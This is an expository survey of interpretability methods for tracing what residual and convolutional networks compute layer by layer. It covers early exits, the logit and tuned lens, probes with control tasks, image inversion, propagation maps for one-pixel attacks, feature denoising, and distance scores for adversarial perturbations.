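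Kaya and colleagues found a clearer case in a VGG-16 that had been deliberately trained to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner. On images with the square, accuracy fell from 87% at the fourth added classifier to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth, and 12% at the network's final output. The square took effect mostly in the last layers, and stopping at an earlier classifier when it was confident enough brought accuracy on these images back up to 84%.

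### Exits trained into a ResNet

Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, examined the same question in pre-activation ResNets with 18, 36 and 54 blocks. They attached early exits, which are classifiers at which the network can stop, to either every block or every sixth block. Each exit bypasses all the later residual branches and sends the stream through the remaining skip connections, including any projections between stages, to an output layer. If those branches added nothing, the exit's output would equal the network's final output.

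Unlike an ordinary probe, these exits shaped the network. Püttschneider and colleagues trained everything together to minimise

$$J = \sum_k \gamma\,\mathcal L(\hat y_k) + \mathcal L(\hat y)$$

where $\mathcal L(\hat y_k)$ is the loss at exit $k$, $\mathcal L(\hat y)$ is the loss of the final output and $\gamma$ sets how much each exit counts. With an exit at every block they used $\gamma = 0.02$, so that 54 exits together weighed about as much as the final output.

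On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steeply over the first exits and levelled off within 30 blocks. Networks of different depths followed nearly the same curve, so most of the extra blocks in a deeper network came after accuracy had levelled off. Test accuracy followed a similar curve, about seven percentage points lower.

They also proved a limit on how late the training loss can fall. Assume that a network of this kind, extended without end, could achieve a loss of at most $\beta\rho^k$ at exit $k$, with $\rho < 1$. Adding up these losses shows that a network trained to within $\delta$ of the best possible objective has

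$$J \le \bar J = \frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\rho} + \beta + \delta$$

whatever its depth. Each exit with a loss above $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\gamma\varepsilon$ to $J$, so there can be at most $\bar J/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ of them. If $\bar J$ were 0.5, for example, at most 25 exits could have a loss above 1, whether the network had 54 blocks or 540.

Because the exits were part of the training objective, the argument does not show that an ordinary ResNet settles equally early. When Püttschneider and colleagues reduced $\gamma$ to 0.002 or less, the earlier exits no longer converged to useful predictions. On the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset, training accuracy kept improving through the whole network. The 54-block network with an exit at every block reached 58.3% test accuracy, while an earlier study reported 62.4% for the same design without exits.

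Later blocks did some damage even on CIFAR-10, though accuracy alone would not show it. The average test loss fell at first and then rose, and every network reached its lowest test loss before the final layer. The rise came from misclassified images, for which the network's confidence in the wrong class kept growing from block to block.

### Reading earlier layers with the final classifier

A probe adds new weights, and those weights may do some of the work. One way to avoid this is to apply the network's own final classifier to an earlier layer. For language models this is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by writing the model's output scores as

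$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{j \ge \ell} F_j(h_j)\Big]\,W_U$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the sum contains all the later corrections and $W_U$ turns the result into a score for each token. The logit lens leaves out the sum. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing.

Applying the final classifier to intermediate layers works reasonably well in GPT-2 but poorly in several other language models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often just the input token. One cause is that later layers may make much the same correction whatever the input. For example, if they always add about 3 to one number in the stream, the final classifier works with values that include this 3, and its predictions can be wrong without it. The directions in which activations vary also shift gradually from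 layer to layer, so the same content may take a different form in earlier layers.

The tuned lens corrects for both. It applies a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ before the final classifier:

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell\big]\,W_U$$

Belrose and colleagues fitted the correction to reproduce the model's own final probabilities, not the true next token, so it was not trained to find correct answers that the model itself does not reach. The corrected predictions were much closer to the model's final output than those of the logit lens, and a correction fitted at one layer usually worked nearly as well at neighbouring layers. The researchers also identified the directions in the residual stream that most affected the corrected predictions and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

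In a transformer, the stream has the same width throughout, so the final classifier can take any layer's activations as input. In ResNet-50, the classifier has 2,048 weights for each class, but the last block of stage 3 produces only 1,024 channels, so the lens can't be applied there without some extra conversion. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) therefore applied the final classifier only to blocks in the last stage of their 110-layer ResNet, whose three stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels. They also built a ten-block network with 100 channels throughout, which avoids the mismatch.

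In every network they tried, accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. In the 110-layer ResNet, they looked at borderline images, where changing the probability by less than 10% would switch the answer between right and wrong. Across the last five blocks, each block corrected a good share of the borderline errors left by the one before, while overall accuracy hardly changed. They explain this with a theory in which each block's correction is a small step that reduces the loss.

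The exits of Püttschneider and colleagues use the skip projections to cross stage boundaries. One could do the same in an ordinary ResNet, since the projections would make the channel counts match. But ordinary training never requires the projections alone to produce output the final classifier can use, so a poor result would be little evidence about the earlier layer.

### A logit lens for blurred and noisy images

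Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as tokens, along with an extra token that the classifier uses to make its prediction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the final classifier to this extra token after each layer of ViT-B/16. They compared the original model with copies trained further on images altered with Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the alterations were not chosen to fool the network.

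Fine-tuning on blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. It made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy images, and fine-tuning on noise improved accuracy on blurred images only a little. With the strongest alterations, the fine-tuned models gave the correct class a higher probability than the other models did in the middle to late layers. The correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer than in the original model, especially for blur.

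The last measurement is looser than prediction depth because it records the first layer at which the correct class ranks first, even if the next layer changes the answer. It also leaves out images for which the correct class never ranks first. Fine-tuning may also have changed the final classifier, which would alter the readout at every layer even if the layers had barely changed. Some of the other evidence supports this explanation. Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder near the end of the network and found that the features of clean and blurred images were about as similar after fine-tuning as before. Fitting a tuned lens separately to each model would help to distinguish changes in the classifier from changes in the layers.

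### Reconstructing the image

A readout can also reconstruct the whole image instead of predicting its class. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained decoder networks to turn activations back into the photographs that produced them, using a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, which has no skip connections. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals but lost fine detail with depth. Even the last layer, which has one score for each of 1,000 classes, gave a blurred image with the colours and the positions of large objects roughly right.

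The blur does not have to mean that the activations contain a blurred image. The decoder minimises the squared difference from the true pixels, and the best output under that rule is an average:

$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb E\,[\,x \mid \phi = \phi_0\,]$$

A decoder trained to minimize squared error outputs the mean of all natural images $x$ that could have produced the activations $\phi_0$, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose two photographs are equally likely and differ only in a ball, which is white (1) in one and black (0) in the other. A grey ball (0.5) gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a white or black ball gives 0.5. The decoder therefore outputs a grey ball, although neither photograph contains one.

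The blur in that example does reflect something the activations don't determine, but a decoder can also blur details that a better one would recover. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw signs of this when they trained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder, purely for reconstruction. Images reconstructed from the fourth convolutional layer were better than those from the first, even though everything in the fourth layer had passed through a first layer of the same design. They attribute part of the difference to the deeper decoder having a better model of what images usually look like.

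A decoder's learned knowledge of images can also add details that the activations don't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on several hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale copies, which hold no colour. The decoders still often coloured grass, sky and trees correctly because they had learned, for example, that grass is usually green. A realistic reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that every detail came from the layer under study.

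The choice of decoder can even reverse the conclusion. An earlier method by Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image whose activations matched the recorded ones. Its pictures from AlexNet's higher layers were sharper but completely lost the colours and positions of objects. The blurrier reconstructions show that these layers retain a good deal of colour, but an analyst who saw only the sharper pictures might conclude that the layers discard it.

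### A classifier that discards nothing

It might seem that a network has to lose most of the image in order to recognise what is in it, since the exact shade of the background rarely matters to the class. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier whose layers can be run exactly in reverse. Each block splits its channels into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and computes

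$$x_{j+1} = \tilde x_j, \qquad \tilde x_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde x_j)$$

If $x_j = 3$, $\tilde x_j = 2$ and $F(2) = 5$, the block outputs 2 and $3 + 5 = 8$. Computing $F(2)$ again and subtracting it from 8 recovers the original 3. This doesn't require inverting $F$, so the branch can contain ReLUs and other steps that lose information. An ordinary residual block isn't always reversible, because two different inputs can produce the same sum. Where the maps have to shrink, i-RevNet rearranges neighbouring positions into extra channels instead of dropping any.

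The network loses information only at the end, when it averages the maps over all positions and projects the result onto the classes. One version with 181 million weights had an error of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-50 with 26 million. Another version with 29 million weights had an error of 26.7%. A network can therefore classify well without losing information along the way, though these versions were either larger or less accurate than the ResNet-50.

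The experiment does not show that ordinary ResNets keep all the information in their input. Although i-RevNet does keep it, classes still became easier to separate with depth. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the reverse computation was highly sensitive to small changes in many directions. The network can greatly shrink class-irrelevant differences between images without removing them, so an image can be reconstructed perfectly even if the classifier barely uses most of the information in it.

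### Available and used information

A successful readout shows that a particular method can extract the information, but the network itself may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language models, found that such models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Something similar can easily happen in an image classifier. A probe might recover the background colour from a late layer because that colour tends to occur with certain classes, or because the network has not removed it.

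The logit lens has the same limitation, and its top prediction can also mislead readers about what an activation does. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a language model processes a sentence about the city of the Eiffel Tower. At the word "Tower" in layer 20, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. But copying that activation into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, a technique called activation patching, changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

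A failed readout also doesn't show that the information is absent. In the sabotaged VGG-16, the fourth added classifier, which was trained to name objects, gave the right answer for most images with the white square, so its predictions didn't reveal the square. But VGG-16 has no skip connections, so information about the square must have reached the later layers through the activations that this classifier received.

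A more powerful probe would miss less of the information in a layer, but its success would be weaker evidence about how the layer represents that information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a layer preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The later blocks of a ResNet are such a probe for the earlier ones. The trend in Alain and Bengio's error rates is informative because their probes were weak, whereas probes as powerful as the rest of the network might have had almost the same error rate at every layer.

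Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for how much a probe can learn by itself. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. These labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. They applied it to ELMo, an older language model, with probes that had to name each word's part of speech:

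| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and far more on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to limit memorisation by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

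Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify the word, so that a probe can look up the word's label. The same could happen with images if an early layer made a telltale cue, such as a blue background, especially easy to detect.

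Some researchers prefer simple probes because they measure what is easy to access. Others object that a network may encode useful properties in ways that a linear probe can't recover. Both simple and complex probes are useful if researchers report them with a control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents selectivity as a check on probes and treats a high value as a sign that the layer encodes the property. High selectivity strengthens the case that the property is available in the layer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it. Control tasks also need adapting for images because they rely on units that recur in new data, such as words, and whole photographs don't recur.

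A probe fitted only to clean images may fail on perturbed ones either because the perturbation has removed the information or because it has moved the activations outside the range the probe was fitted on. Fitting a second probe to perturbed images and testing it on new perturbed images can help distinguish these cases. If the second probe succeeds, the information is still present, but in a form the first probe could not decode.

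## Maps of the difference between clean and perturbed activations

The difference between clean and perturbed activations shows what a perturbation changed, without a fitted probe or an interpretation of each channel. Each channel has its own grid of differences, and there are far too many to look at, so researchers combine them into one picture per layer. Danilo Vargas and Jiawei Su introduced this method in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*. They called the pictures propagation maps and used them to follow one-pixel attacks through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

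### How to compute a propagation map

Let $FM_{i,k}$ be the feature map of channel $k$ at layer $i$ for the clean image, and $FM^{adv}_{i,k}$ the same map for the perturbed copy. The 2019 preprint subtracts them position by position, then takes either the maximum or the mean over the layer's $n_k$ channels:

$$PM_i^{\max} = \max_k\big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\big), \qquad PM_i^{avg} = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_k \big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\big)$$

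Each map has the same height and width as the layer's feature maps. The top of the colour scale is the largest value in that layer's clean feature maps. A bright spot therefore marks a difference about as large as the layer's strongest clean activation.

These formulas don't take absolute values, which can change the result considerably. Suppose a layer has two channels whose clean activations at one position are 2.0 and 1.0, and whose perturbed activations there are 1.5 and 1.8. The differences are 0.5 and −0.8.

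| | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed in 2019 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| With absolute values | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The printed maximum ignores the larger change because that change is negative, and in the printed mean the two changes partly cancel. Vargas and Su probably intended absolute values, since their abstract refers to absolute differences and both formulas in the 2020 workshop version include absolute values. But they describe the maps in the same words in both versions, so it is unclear whether they used absolute values to produce the pictures.

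Clean minus perturbed is negative wherever the perturbation raises an activation. If a channel goes from 0 to 3, the difference is −3, and the printed maximum leaves it out if any other channel stays the same or falls. The map would therefore mostly show activity that the perturbation removed rather than activity it created.

Absolute values solve this problem, but they make increases and decreases look alike. A diverging colour scale centred on zero distinguishes them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses one for the first-layer activations of a ResNet on a perturbed photograph of a bird, with negative values in blue and positive values in red. The same scale would work for differences in a single channel. For a whole layer, an analyst could draw one map of the largest increase in any channel at each position and another of the largest decrease.

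### How a one-pixel change spreads

In the successful attack that Vargas and Su show in detail, the maximum map starts as a small spot and spreads with depth. By the last layer, the change strongly affects more than a quarter of the positions. The maximum map strengthens and fades in waves, while the mean map keeps roughly the same strength throughout. The difference is much larger in some channels than in others. All the successful attacks they examined had similar maps.

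The differences spread partly because receptive fields grow with depth. After sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of 1, a change in one pixel can affect a block 33 positions wide, while a whole CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide. A change in almost any pixel can therefore affect every position by the end of a deep ResNet. The differences can also stay strong as they spread, which is the more informative finding.

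The strength of a map also depends on how the analyst combines the channels. The maximum takes the largest difference across channels at each position, so it tends to rise with the number of channels. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a large difference at any position, independently of the others. About 15% of positions would have at least one large difference with 16 channels, compared with about 47% with 64 channels. ResNets for CIFAR-10 often widen from 16 to 64 channels, so a maximum map could brighten with depth even if no channel became more sensitive.

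The mean has the opposite weakness of hiding a large change in a few channels. If one channel out of 64 changes by 6.4 and the rest don't change, the mean is only 0.1. This may matter often in practice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier defences based on the observation that the features attacks exploit are often concentrated in specific channels. Drawing both maps, as Vargas and Su did, helps distinguish a broad change from one confined to a few channels.

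### What the colours mean

Since each layer has its own colour scale, brightness shows the difference as a share of that layer's largest clean activation. Suppose the difference is 2 in a layer whose largest clean activation is 4, and 3 in a later layer whose largest is 12. The later map will look half as bright even though the difference is larger. One unusually high clean activation can also darken a whole map.

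Using the same scale for every layer would keep the sizes comparable but might make small differences invisible. For example, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares clean and perturbed activations in ResNet-50. The squared differences in the early layers are so close together that a plot can hide the contrast between methods, while those in the last stage are larger. An analyst can avoid much of the confusion by printing the largest clean activation and the largest difference beside each map.

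Vargas and Su dropped the scaling when they averaged the mean maps of many attacks, because they wanted to see where the changes occurred rather than how strong they were. In these averaged maps, the influence of successful attacks widens and grows stronger in deeper layers, especially near the centre. But without the scaling, some of the apparent growth could come from larger activations in those layers.

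### Attacks that fail

To check whether a strong difference in the last layer explains why the network changed its answer, Vargas and Su moved the altered pixel so that the attack failed, and drew the maps again. For a photograph of a cat, the difference had almost disappeared by the last layer. If they had stopped there, they could easily have concluded that the difference fades out when an attack fails.

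Two other examples contradict that conclusion. For a photograph of a horse, the difference was at least as strong as in the successful attack, but the network still classified it as a horse. This attack arguably came close to working, since the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%. For an aeroplane, the difference was similarly strong, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

The larger sample of 1,000 trials, in which 318 attacks succeeded and 682 failed, gave a similar result. The pixels in the failed attacks tended to lie farther from the centre of the image, and their influence was more evenly spread. But when Vargas and Su averaged the differences at each layer, the results for the two groups were very similar, so the average size of the difference did not indicate whether an attack had worked.

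The two-channel example helps explain why. Suppose the first activation supports "cat", the second supports "dog", and the network predicts the class with the higher activation. The clean image has activations of 2.0 and 1.0, so the network predicts "cat". One perturbed copy has activations of 1.5 and 1.8, so the prediction becomes "dog". Another has 2.5 and 1.8, so the prediction is still "cat". In both copies, the first activation changes by 0.5 and the second by 0.8. With absolute values, the maximum is 0.8 and the mean is 0.65 for both, so the maps are identical even though only one copy changes the prediction.

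Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, looked for large, harmless changes on purpose. They trained a small network that receives a classifier's final feature maps $f$ and outputs a change $\delta$ to them. The training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \lambda\, D(f+\delta,\, f) - M(\delta)$$

where $D$ measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change, $M$ is the size of $\delta$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This rewards changes that are as large as possible but barely affect the output. Across image classification and two other vision tasks, these changes consistently did less damage than random noise of the same strength. The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to its effect, even in the last feature maps before the classifier.

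A comparison that takes direction into account may do better. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares an image's activations at each layer of a ResNet-20 with the average activations of its class. Clean images become more similar to the average of their correct class with depth, while adversarial images deviate from this trend. A threshold on the similarity can separate clean images from adversarial ones, which is a different task from Vargas and Su's comparison of successful and failed attacks.

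Failed attacks are a useful control because they differ from successful ones only in outcome. Harmless alterations of the image are another useful control. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses them to judge how much growth between layers is normal.

### Whether receptive fields are the vulnerable part

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found a successful one-pixel change for 1,638 of them on the ResNet. For each success, they applied the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, and separately to a pixel chosen at random. They repeated the test on LeNet, a much shallower convolutional network.

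| | ResNet | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, with a search for the best pixel | 33% | 59% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 31.3% | 33.1% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 3.1% | 4.9% |

On the ResNet, a change that worked at one pixel was ten times as likely to work at an adjacent pixel as at a random one. The vulnerability therefore often extends beyond a single pixel, although more than two thirds of the adjacent changes failed.

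Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable parts of the network are receptive fields, not pixels or neurons. They reasoned that adjacent pixels fall within the same receptive field, so changing either one has the same effect on a convolution. This isn't quite right, because a filter has a different weight for each pixel in its window, so making the same change to an adjacent pixel generally alters a given output of the convolution by a different amount.

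A simpler explanation is that a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. If the altered pixel moves one step, the pattern of differences it causes in the first convolution also moves one step, and the surrounding image is nearly the same. Later layers may well respond similarly to the shifted pattern. At a random position, the surroundings are usually quite different. This would explain the results even if no receptive field is especially vulnerable.

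They also cited the similar success rates for adjacent pixels on the two networks as support, reasoning that networks with similar architectures have similar receptive fields. But receptive fields grow very differently in LeNet and a deep ResNet, so the similarity could equally be evidence against the claim. A better test would move the pixel two, three or more steps and check whether the success rate drops at a distance that matches some layer's receptive field.

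Later work supports the finding that vulnerable pixels cluster. *Visualizing One Pixel Attack Using Adversarial Maps* (Wang, Sun and Wang, 2020) found that the positions of successful attacks always form regions. Attacks were also more likely to succeed in areas of high saliency, where the class score is most sensitive to the pixels. This suggests that the image's content at least partly determines where the vulnerable regions are.

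### The saliency hypothesis

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of a class, usually measured as the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Vargas and Su suggested that adversarial perturbations work by disturbing this map. They compared the attack to a magician who draws the audience's eye to one hand while the other does the trick. They did not test the idea. Propagation maps could not have settled it, because these maps measure changes in activations without reference to any class.

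In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) later tested it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared saliency maps for clean and adversarial images, and also used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their effect on a class score. They made the adversarial images with PGD and the pixel attack of Su and colleagues.

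The pixel attack moved saliency for the predicted class towards the altered pixels and shifted the Grad-CAM maps either towards or away from those pixels. PGD made saliency more diffuse. It left the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class on the same region but badly distorted the map for the true class.

Kotyan and Vargas regard both results as support for the hypothesis. The pixel-attack result fits it, but PGD changed the network's prediction while the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class stayed in place, which doesn't seem like misdirection. If the hypothesis covers maps that move, blur or stay in place, it is hard to know what result would count against it.

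When maps for the predicted class are compared, both the image and the class also change, since the clean image's map is for the true class and the adversarial image's map is for the wrong one. Maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ on a single unaltered photograph, so part of the shift may come from the change of class rather than the change to the image. Kotyan and Vargas avoided this problem by also comparing maps for the same class. There, the pixel attack barely changed the maps for the true class and mainly affected those for the wrong one.

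The maps were judged by eye and failed attacks were not included, so it is unclear whether failed attacks disturb saliency as much as successful ones. That seems possible, given how similar the propagation maps were.

*STROKE* (2026) presents an attack that covers small parts of an image, and reports that Grad-CAM maps often shift to other regions afterwards. Here too, the map for the attacked image is computed for the new, wrong prediction.

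### Noise in feature maps under attack

PGD alters pixels all over the image, so a change in the feature maps can't be traced to a single starting point. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) therefore asked whether the maps still respond to the right parts of the image. They placed the clean and perturbed maps of a channel side by side, without subtracting them. The maps came from the second stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 256.

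In Xie and colleagues' main example, the network mistook a digital clock for a space heater. The feature map for the clean image was bright mainly on the informative parts, while the map for the perturbed image was also bright across regions with no relevant content. They call this feature noise. They say the disturbance grows from layer to layer until "hallucinated" activations overwhelm those that come from the real content.

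Unlike a map of absolute differences, a side-by-side comparison lets the reader see that the background activity is new. But it covers only one channel at a time, so the impression depends on which channels the researchers show. Xie and colleagues picked the channel in their main example at random and describe the others as typical. That is better than choosing the most striking cases, though the pictures still cover only a few of the stage's 512 channels.

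The interpretation also assumes, as the paper states, that strong activations indicate meaningful content. But a channel can be bright on the background without affecting the answer, as the earlier ear detector example showed.

They also acknowledge that the noise is easy to see but hard to measure. Comparing its level between networks is particularly difficult because a change in architecture or training tends to change the size and distribution of all the activations. A map might look cleaner only because its activations are smaller. They still believe that the noise is a real effect of adversarial images.

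Counting active features gives a rough measure of extra activity within one network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counts them in a ResNet-18, using sparse autoencoders fitted to its layers. Images perturbed with PGD activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in the early and middle layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last stage. This fits the idea that extra activity builds up with depth.

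FGSM images, however, activated 1.3 times as many features as clean images after the first convolution but only 1.02 times as many in the last stage, so not every attack sharply increases late activity. The count is also an imperfect measure, since an autoencoder may activate extra features merely because the activations differ from those it was trained on.

### What denoising adds as evidence

If feature noise causes the wrong answers, removing it should make a network more robust. Xie and colleagues added denoising blocks to a ResNet to find out. In their best version, the block replaces the activations $x_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

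$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The weight $f(x_i, x_j)$ depends on how similar the activations at the two positions are, and $C(x)$ rescales the result. Averaging weakens isolated noise but tends to preserve patterns that occur in several places. A 1 × 1 convolution then processes the averages, and a skip connection adds the result to the block's input. The denoising block is therefore a residual block whose branch contains a filter.

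"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage, and trained the whole network on images attacked by PGD (adversarial training). In tests where the attacker had full access to the network, including the new blocks, the blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack.

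Adversarial training accounts for most of this robustness, since it produced the 52.5% without any denoising. Denoising added the other 3.2 points, and even a simple 3 × 3 average helped. This gain doesn't come merely from a larger network. Four blocks with only the 1 × 1 convolution did worse than every denoising version, although several of those versions had the same number of learned weights as these blocks. Four ordinary residual blocks also did worse.

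These controls are good evidence that filtering helps an adversarially trained network withstand this attack, but much weaker evidence that the visible noise caused its errors. Xie and colleagues show that maps look cleaner after the filter, but averaging smooths almost any map, and they had no measure of noise to relate to the gain in accuracy. They also trained all the layers together with the new blocks, so the rest of the network could have changed in ways the pictures don't show.

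Some of their other results make the explanation less straightforward:

- When they kept the filter but removed the 1 × 1 convolution, accuracy under the 10-step attack was 52.1%, slightly below the network with no denoising blocks. They infer that filtering also removes useful signal, and that the network has to learn how to combine the filtered and original activations.
- Filters that average only over nearby positions gave no convincing benefit against attackers without access to the network. Accuracy was between 43.6% and 44.4%, compared with 44.1% for blocks with no filter. Averaging over the whole map did better, at about 46%.
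- The denoising blocks also helped on clean images, where there is no attack to create noise. With adversarial training, accuracy on clean images was 65.3% with the blocks and 62.3% without them.

The gain on clean images is almost as large as the gain under the 10-step attack, so perhaps the blocks make adversarial training work better in general, for example by combining information from distant parts of the image. When Xie and colleagues trained the networks only on clean images, the blocks made no significant difference. This shows that the blocks don't help under every kind of training, but it doesn't show that the visible noise causes the errors.

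The same uncertainty applies to later defences. Gonçalves and colleagues tested the two defences that suppress suspicious channels on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 50.0% with one and 51.3% with the other. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy fell from 44.3% to 43.4% and 43.7% respectively. Suppressing the channels may have weakened one kind of attack without removing the underlying vulnerability.

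Their own method learns a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 for each channel. It can weaken the channel by multiplying its activations by $1-s$, or strengthen it by multiplying them by $1+s$. In their examples, strengthening shifted the Grad-CAM maps towards irrelevant regions, such as the sky around an aeroplane, while weakening shifted them back towards the object. With the weakened activations, accuracy was 58.7% under the PGD attack, 9.5 points higher than the original network's, and 47.3% under AutoAttack, 3.0 points higher.

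In the pictures, background activity seems connected with wrong answers, but the training encouraged that connection by penalising the network whenever the strengthened activations gave a better prediction than the weakened ones. A more direct test would leave an ordinary trained network unchanged, replace only the background activations of an attacked image with their clean values, and see whether the correct answer returned.

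## Numerical scores of the difference, layer by layer

Propagation maps show where clean and perturbed activations differ. Researchers usually reduce the difference at each layer to one number so they can follow a perturbation through many layers or average over many images. They use several such scores, and the same perturbation can grow by one score and shrink by another.

### Four ways to measure the difference

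Treat all of a layer's activations for the clean image as one vector $h$, and those for the perturbed copy as $h'$. The length of a vector, $\|h\|$, is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Four scores are common:

- Euclidean distance is the length of the difference, $\|h'-h\|$.
- Distance per element adjusts that length for the number of activations in the layer.
- Relative distance is $\|h'-h\|/\|h\|$, the difference as a share of the clean activations.
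- Cosine distance is $1-\dfrac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

Suppose the difference has length 1 at one layer and 2 at a later layer, while the length of the clean vector grows from 10 to 40. The Euclidean distance doubles, but the relative distance halves, from 0.1 to 0.05. If the network rescales its activations before using them, the relative distance is probably the better guide to what later layers receive. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) averages the relative distance over a batch of inputs to score each layer.

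Cosine distance can disagree with both. In this example, a layer has two activations, which are 3 and 4 for the clean image:

| Perturbed activations | Euclidean | Relative | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 3 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The first perturbation doubles both activations, so the angle stays the same and the cosine distance is zero. The second is much smaller, but it reverses which activation is higher, and that could easily affect the answer more.

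Cosine distances also need a reference point, because a distance of 0.1 might be large in one layer and small in another. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the cosine distance between two images can't exceed 1, and even unrelated photographs may have a distance well below 1.

### Layers of different sizes

The first stage of ResNet-18 outputs 64 maps of 56 × 56, or 200,704 activations. The second outputs 128 maps of 28 × 28, or 100,352 activations, half as many. If every activation changes by 0.1 in both stages, the Euclidean distance is $0.1\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of activations. The distance falls from 44.8 in the first stage to 31.7 in the second, even though the activations are equally sensitive.

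Dividing the Euclidean distance by $n$ overcorrects, and the score rises by 41% at the same boundary, from 0.000223 to 0.000316. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the correct value of 0.1 in both stages. Averaging the squared differences works equally well. The relative distance needs no adjustment, because its numerator and denominator cover the same activations.

Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, instead divided each distance by the average distance between the activations of two different clean images at the same layer. A score of 1 means that the perturbation moved the activations as far as swapping the image for another one typically would. This corrects for a layer's size and the usual spread of its activations, and it also works for cosine distance.

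### Amplification in image classifiers

An early measurement comes from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a network to remove adversarial perturbations from images before they were classified by Inception v3, a model with no residual stream. On the stronger attacks in one test set, the network reduced the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

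To find out why, they computed the relative distance at each layer, measuring lengths as sums of absolute values, and averaged it over 30 images. The small difference left after cleaning grew from layer to layer, which they call error amplification. At the top layer, it was far larger than the difference caused by Gaussian noise and close to the difference caused by the untreated attack.

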